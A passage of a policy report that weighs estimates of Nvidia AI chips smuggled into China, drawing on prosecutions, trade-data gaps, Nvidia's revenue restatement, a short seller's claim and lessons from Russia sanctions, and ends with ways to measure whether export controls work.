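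The detection rate matters most in the diversion method. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent, with a range that starts at 10 percent and ends at 60 or 80 percent in different parts of its report. It chose the median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that 130,000 H100 equivalents of the alleged diversion really reached China:

- If investigators have found 10 percent of all smuggling, the total is 1.3 million.
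- If they have found 25 percent, it is 520,000.
- If they have found 80 percent, it is about 163,000.

A method biologists use to count fish can also estimate what share of smuggling operations is detected. Suppose prosecutors have found 10 operations and journalists, working separately, have found 12, with 4 on both lists. The journalists found 40 percent of the prosecutors' cases, so they have probably found about 40 percent of all cases, which puts the total at around 30. But reporters can learn of cases from indictments, and prosecutors can learn of them from newspapers. When this increases the overlap between the lists, the method underestimates the total.

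Two cases also make up most of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in the list of allegations. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 and Megaspeed for about 111,000. The Megaspeed figure is based on a gap of about 50,000 chips, because the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the remaining chips may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't visit, and Epoch AI says it's possible that none went to China. If none did, the alleged total would fall by almost two-fifths.

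Epoch AI's yearly figures suggest that the number of smuggled chips grew from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their total computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents. Computing power grew faster because smugglers had moved on to more powerful Blackwell chips.

### Prosecutions and trade records

Prosecutors count only what they think they can prove, so their cases give a lower bound on how many chips get through. The largest numbers in press releases can be too high for this purpose, because they often include attempted exports or servers that may not have left the declared country.

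At Epoch AI's conversion rate, the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in the Super Micro case are equivalent to about 29,000 H100s. Hao Global's guilty plea covers 1,776 H100s, and another case involved 400 older A100s, equivalent to 126 H100s. The three cases total roughly 31,000 H100 equivalents, or about 5 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

The Super Micro indictment also alleges that most of Company-1's servers went to China. If "most" means at least half of the $2.5 billion, the lower bound rises to about 72,000. The charges against two of the defendants are still unproven, so a count of only admitted smuggling would be far smaller.

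Headlines can also overstate the scale of smuggling. CBS News describes a $300 million smuggling case against Greg Lui, a California businessman who has pleaded not guilty. But the 100 H100 servers that it says his company bought from one manufacturer were worth a little over $22 million. Anyone adding up cases has to choose between these figures.

Public documents reveal even less. C4ADS (2026), the nonprofit that worked with CBS News, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also searched six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, usually as a small part of much larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips that a document named,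 and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

National trade statistics can include shipments whose paperwork doesn't name the chip. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference. A smuggler has good reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs but less reason to hide it from Chinese customs, because selling these chips inside China is legal.

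At $43,000 per chip, the price in the Indonesian deal, $3.2 billion would buy about 74,000 Blackwell chips. But the servers may have contained cheaper chips, or no Nvidia chips at all. Countries' trade figures also often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as one side leaving out goods in transit. And the comparison misses goods that smugglers declared as something else on arrival or sent through another country.

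Chinese planning documents show demand more than deliveries. Reuters reviewed over 150 procurement notices, investment plans and other records and found projects worth $3.2 billion built around restricted Nvidia chips (*Jensen Huang exit, US scrutiny imperil US$3 billion in Chinese AI projects*, carried by The Business Times). The total includes buildings and power systems, as well as plans that may never go ahead. One site in Gansu was due to receive thousands of chips by the end of 2026, and it is unclear whether they arrived. Some projects use the H800, which Chinese companies could buy legally until late 2023.

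### Nvidia's sales by customer headquarters

Nvidia switched from classifying sales by billing address to classifying them by customer headquarters, which it called "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue," and restated earlier years to match. The change added $7.9 billion, the figure CBS News reported, to China's total for 2024.

The number is correct, but it covers Nvidia's fiscal 2025, which ended on January 26, 2025. Nvidia's restated accounts show $25.0 billion of sales to customers headquartered in China. Before the restatement, the figure was $17.1 billion, according to *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* on Bullfincher, a site that collects company data. The table shows how the restatement reallocated the rest of the sales, in billions of dollars.

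| Location | By billing address | By customer headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Singapore and all other countries | 31.6 | 4.4 | −27.2 |

Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore. Customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China bought only $4.4 billion, so at least $19.3 billion of the Singapore billing was for companies headquartered in one of those three places. When revenue was counted by customer headquarters instead of billing address, most of the amount that moved was from American customers, so a Singapore billing address was not good evidence of a Chinese buyer. CNA reported that Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary booked 72 percent more revenue in 2025, but the whole company grew by 65 percent in its nearest fiscal year.

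The $7.9 billion covers every kind of product Nvidia sells, including graphics cards for games, so it is not an estimate of smuggled or even restricted chips. Lenovo probably counts as a Chinese customer. If so, Nvidia would report a graphics chip for a Lenovo computer sold in Germany as a sale to China.

Nvidia was also legally selling the H20, a weaker AI chip designed for China, throughout that year. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. About $4.6 billion of that seems to fall in the quarter that ended in April, which leaves roughly $13 billion for fiscal 2025. That would be about half of Nvidia's sales to customers headquartered in China, or about three-quarters of what it billed to China under the old method.

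Nvidia's figures also leave out the sales that matter most for diversion. Nvidia classifies revenue by the headquarters of its direct customer, whereas BIS looks at the ultimate parent. CBS News reports that Nvidia counts sales to RiCloud as American, although RiCloud's parent is in Shenzhen. Nvidia probably also counted as American its sales of the chips in the servers that Aivres exported to Southeast Asia and in those that Super Micro sold to Company-1.

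A more recent quarterly report from Nvidia shows the effect of losing the H20. Customers headquartered in China bought $4.6 billion of products from Nvidia in the three months to April 26, 2026, down from $9.7 billion a year earlier. Nvidia shipped $4.6 billion of Hopper data center chips to China in the earlier quarter and none in the later one, which explains about 90 percent of the fall. The report doesn't show what Chinese customers were still buying, which could have been graphics chips and networking equipment, or data center products for use abroad.

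That quarter fell within the year when sellers were unsure whether the headquarters test applied. If Chinese subsidiaries were rushing to buy chips, they weren't buying many directly from Nvidia. They could still have bought from server makers, and those sales would not appear under China.

NVIDIA (2026) told investors in August that its forecast assumed no revenue from China for data center computing. China could still be using many Nvidia chips, because the assumption covers only Nvidia's own sales there.

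### The claim that China drives over 20 percent of revenue

A much larger estimate, that more than 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue still came from Chinese demand, began to circulate in 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted it in a June 1 letter to Nvidia's general counsel and audit committee chair (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She attributed it to Culper Research, a small New York firm whose May 13 report seems to be the first source of the claim in this form.

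Culper is a short seller that had bet against Nvidia when it published the report, so it stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell. It used corporate filings from Singapore and Malaysia, social media posts and interviews with employees of Chinese companies, according to CBS News' *Nvidia short-seller warned in May of CEO Jensen Huang's ties*. Culper's financial motive is a reason to check its arithmetic, but it doesn't make the filings false, and Culper wrote about Megaspeed six months before BIS put the company on the Entity List.

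Culper's claim is narrower than some later versions because it covers only Nvidia's *compute* revenue. In the summary Hedge Fund Alpha reprinted as *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp*, Culper wrote that "over 20%" of that revenue in fiscal 2026 was "driven by China," through both illegal diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries. Nvidia's data center compute revenue that year was $162.4 billion, so 20 percent is about $32 billion, while 20 percent of all its revenue would be $43 billion. "Driven by China" also covers both smuggled servers and servers that an operator in Johor lawfully bought and rented to ByteDance.

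The flows that have a dollar figure in Culper's summary total about $14 billion, well short of $32 billion. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit imported $4.6 billion of products in 14 months, and Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers in two years. The total also includes the full cost of a $4.3 billion data center that allegedly has Megaspeed as an important customer, and a planned $2.5 billion sale of chips for ByteDance's use. The rest of the $32 billion would have to come from sales that Culper inferred rather than traced. Culper quotes a former Nvidia employee who estimated that 20 to 40 percent of the data center business was still Chinese.

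The independent estimates can also be used to check Culper's figure. Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case imply a price of about $17,700 per H100 equivalent. At that price, the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2025 would have cost $8.5 billion. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million for remote use would add $18.2 billion, though operators probably bought those chips over several years. The total is about $27 billion, somewhat less than Culper's figure, and part of it went to server makers rather than to Nvidia. Using the upper ends of both ranges would put the total well above $32 billion, so Culper could be right, but its claim is at the high end of what the other evidence supports.

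Other analysts had suggested similar numbers. Maher, in *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*, cites Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson, who estimated in mid-2025 that Chinese demand accounted for at least 25 percent of Nvidia's chips and perhaps 40 percent of revenue. Wells Fargo gave a figure of 20 to 25 percent of data center revenue, which it attributed to Nvidia and which covered the period before the April 2025 restrictions. As Maher points out, these estimates use different definitions, so similar numbers don't mean that they confirm one another.

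### Russia after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies restricted sales of chips and many other goods to Russia. Researchers have measured the effects of these restrictions better than those of the AI chip restrictions, partly because they could obtain Russian customs records of individual shipments.

Goods soon began to reach Russia through other countries. In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), the economists Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov compared Western exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods to Russia's neighbors. Exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose, especially for sanctioned goods. The comparison helps to rule out ordinary economic growth in these countries as the explanation, because growth should have raised imports of both. But the extra trade through these countries was small compared with the fall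 in direct exports to Russia.

Other routes, especially through China and Hong Kong, made up much of the difference. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics, found that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of "battlefield" goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 percent less than before the controls. These goods are electronics and other parts that Ukraine and its allies consider most important for weapons.

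Value can hide a larger fall in quantity, because Russian buyers were paying more. A Bank of Finland study from 2025 found that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for controlled goods rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for the same kinds of goods sold elsewhere. If the value of imports falls by 10 percent while prices rise by 87 percent, the quantity falls by about half:

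0.90 ÷ 1.87 ≈ 0.48

These two figures cover different goods and years, so this is only an illustration. But the same problem affects the $3.2 billion gap in Malaysia's trade with China. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price. If Chinese customs recorded the higher price, the gap would represent half to two-thirds as many chips as it would at the server maker's price.

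Controls on Russia also caused delays. Imports fell sharply in the first months, until buyers found new suppliers. Buyers faced delays again in 2024, when Chinese banks held up payments after the United States threatened to sanction banks that supported Russia's military industry. Delays may matter more for AI chips. By August 2026 Nvidia had the successor to its Blackwell chips in full production, so a smuggled server that arrives a year late is worth much less to a company trying to build a leading model.

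The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations looked at why American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. In a September 2024 report, its staff criticized AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments for relying on distributors without auditing them closely enough, and for doing too little to trace chips that investigators had found. In a December report, the staff criticized BIS for relying on chipmakers to comply voluntarily.

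Russian missile parts are a poor comparison for AI chips. Many of those parts cost a few dollars and also go into washing machines or cars. Dozens of companies make them, and thousands of small traders sell them. An eight-chip AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and outside China, Nvidia and a few other companies make nearly all the chips for such servers. A company selling these servers can afford to spend far more on checking each buyer, and an inspector can look for the power supply they need.

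But smuggling AI servers also pays much better. At a markup of 50 to 100 percent, one $344,000 server brings in an extra $172,000 to $344,000, before the smuggler's costs. A trader of cheap parts would have to sell a lot of them to earn that much. Chinese AI companies can also often rent the chips they can't buy, whereas Russia needs to physically have the chips it puts in missiles. So even if checks on AI servers worked much better than those on small parts, Chinese companies might lose less computing power than the smuggling figures suggest.

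### Where the estimates agree and clash

The three smuggling estimates, the prosecutions and the trade data all suggest that at least tens of thousands of covered chips have reached China. The researchers agree that smuggling increased in 2025. Hao Global has pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia's chips, and Super Micro's contractor has pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the controls. It is therefore no longer reasonable to claim, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did in May 2025, that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion."

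Epoch AI and ChinaTalk differ on how much of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is roughly a third, while ChinaTalk's is 16 percent of a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The gap is partly due to ChinaTalk including remote access in its total. Without remote access, smuggled chips make up 25 percent.

Some figures for China's computing power may also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power after official Nvidia exports paused. But Epoch AI didn't add smuggled chips to its ownership data until April 30, 2026, according to its *Changelog*, apparently after it had made that comparison. ChinaTalk puts all of Huawei's chips at about 700,000 H100 equivalents, only slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

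### Telling a working rule from a shortage

Even a perfect count of the chips that get through wouldn't show whether a rule had worked. Chinese companies may receive fewer chips because BIS is stopping more shipments, because Nvidia can't make enough, or because their own government doesn't want them to buy. All three seem to have happened.

China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed its export again in July 2025. Culper saw large declines in shipments in early 2026 and attributed them to Chinese policy. Supply has also been short. The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Chinese companies ordered about 6 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 chips but expected to receive only tens of thousands within four months.

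Smuggling can also fall because the rules get looser. The Financial Times found that over $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China in the roughly three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to drop when the restriction ended. An official looking only at the number of smuggled chips might have attributed the drop to better enforcement.

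Buyers also react before a rule takes effect. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia were 366 percent higher in March 2025 than a year before. The gap in the headquarters test began two months after that, so it can't have caused the rise, although Tom's Hardware later linked the two. A more likely reason is that buyers were stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date.

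Prices would help to separate these causes. The table shows how each cause should affect the price of a smuggled chip in China, relative to its price elsewhere, and the number of chips that arrive.

| Change | Chinese price compared with elsewhere | Smuggled chips reaching China |
|---|---|---|
| BIS and sellers stop more front companies | Rises | Fall |
| Nvidia makes many more chips | Changes little, since prices fall everywhere | Probably rise |
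| The Chinese government discourages purchases | Falls | Fall |
| Chinese AI companies need more computing power | Rises | Rise |

The existing price data are too thin to support an estimate. Epoch AI lists one deal in which $180 million of servers sold for $230 million, a markup of 28 percent, and another in which about $50 million of servers sold for $103 million. Neither is part of a regular series. The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which makes a severe shortage at that time seem unlikely. BIS analysts could record Chinese prices for each chip model every month at little cost, since vendors advertise openly.

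A random sample would deal with the unknown detection rate. BIS could pick 2,000 serial numbers from all the Blackwell chips sold to Southeast Asia and require their owners to prove where each one is. If 100 of them were in China, the true share would probably be between 4 and 6 percent, regardless of how much smuggling reporters and prosecutors had found. Owners who couldn't account for a chip would make the result less certain, but their number would also be useful. BIS should also record each owner's ultimate parent and main customers, which would give the first direct estimate of how many chips Chinese companies own abroad.

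The November 2026 rules also allow a comparison, if someone collects the data in time. Malaysia and Brazil now have the same license requirement, but reports that Nvidia halted shipments mention only the four Southeast Asian countries. If shipments to Brazil continued while those to Malaysia stopped, that would suggest Nvidia's own caution, rather than the license requirement, caused most of the early drop. Brazil has far fewer Chinese customers, so a researcher would need to compare similar buyers in each country, such as local banks and universities, before drawing any conclusion about Chinese access.
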